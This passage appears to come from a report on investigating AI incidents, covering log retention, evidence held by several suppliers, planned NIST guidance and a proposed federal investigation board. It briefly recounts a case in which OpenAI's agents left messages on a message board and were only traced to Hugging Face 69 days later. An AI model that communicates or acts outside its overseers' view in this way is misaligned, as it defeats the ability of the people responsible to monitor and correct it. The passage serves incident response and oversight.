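The July case also shows that an organisation may need to keep its logs for more than two months. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May, and investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face 69 days later. A company that deleted logs after 30 days would by then have lost the first 39 days of records. Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected system in early July, it wiped the message board without understanding what the board meant.

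The organisation that suffers an incident often holds none of the evidence. The model's developer, a cloud provider and a reseller may each have part of it, and the workshop report found that purchasing arrangements can limit access. Participants called for contracts that require suppliers to report incidents, preserve evidence and allow audits. They also wanted common formats for incident records, so that investigators could reconstruct an agent's actions across several companies' systems.

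NIST plans to update its guide to handling cybersecurity incidents so that it covers AI systems, including malfunctions that involve no attacker. It may also revise its guidance on logs. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity and AI incidents but have no regulatory powers.
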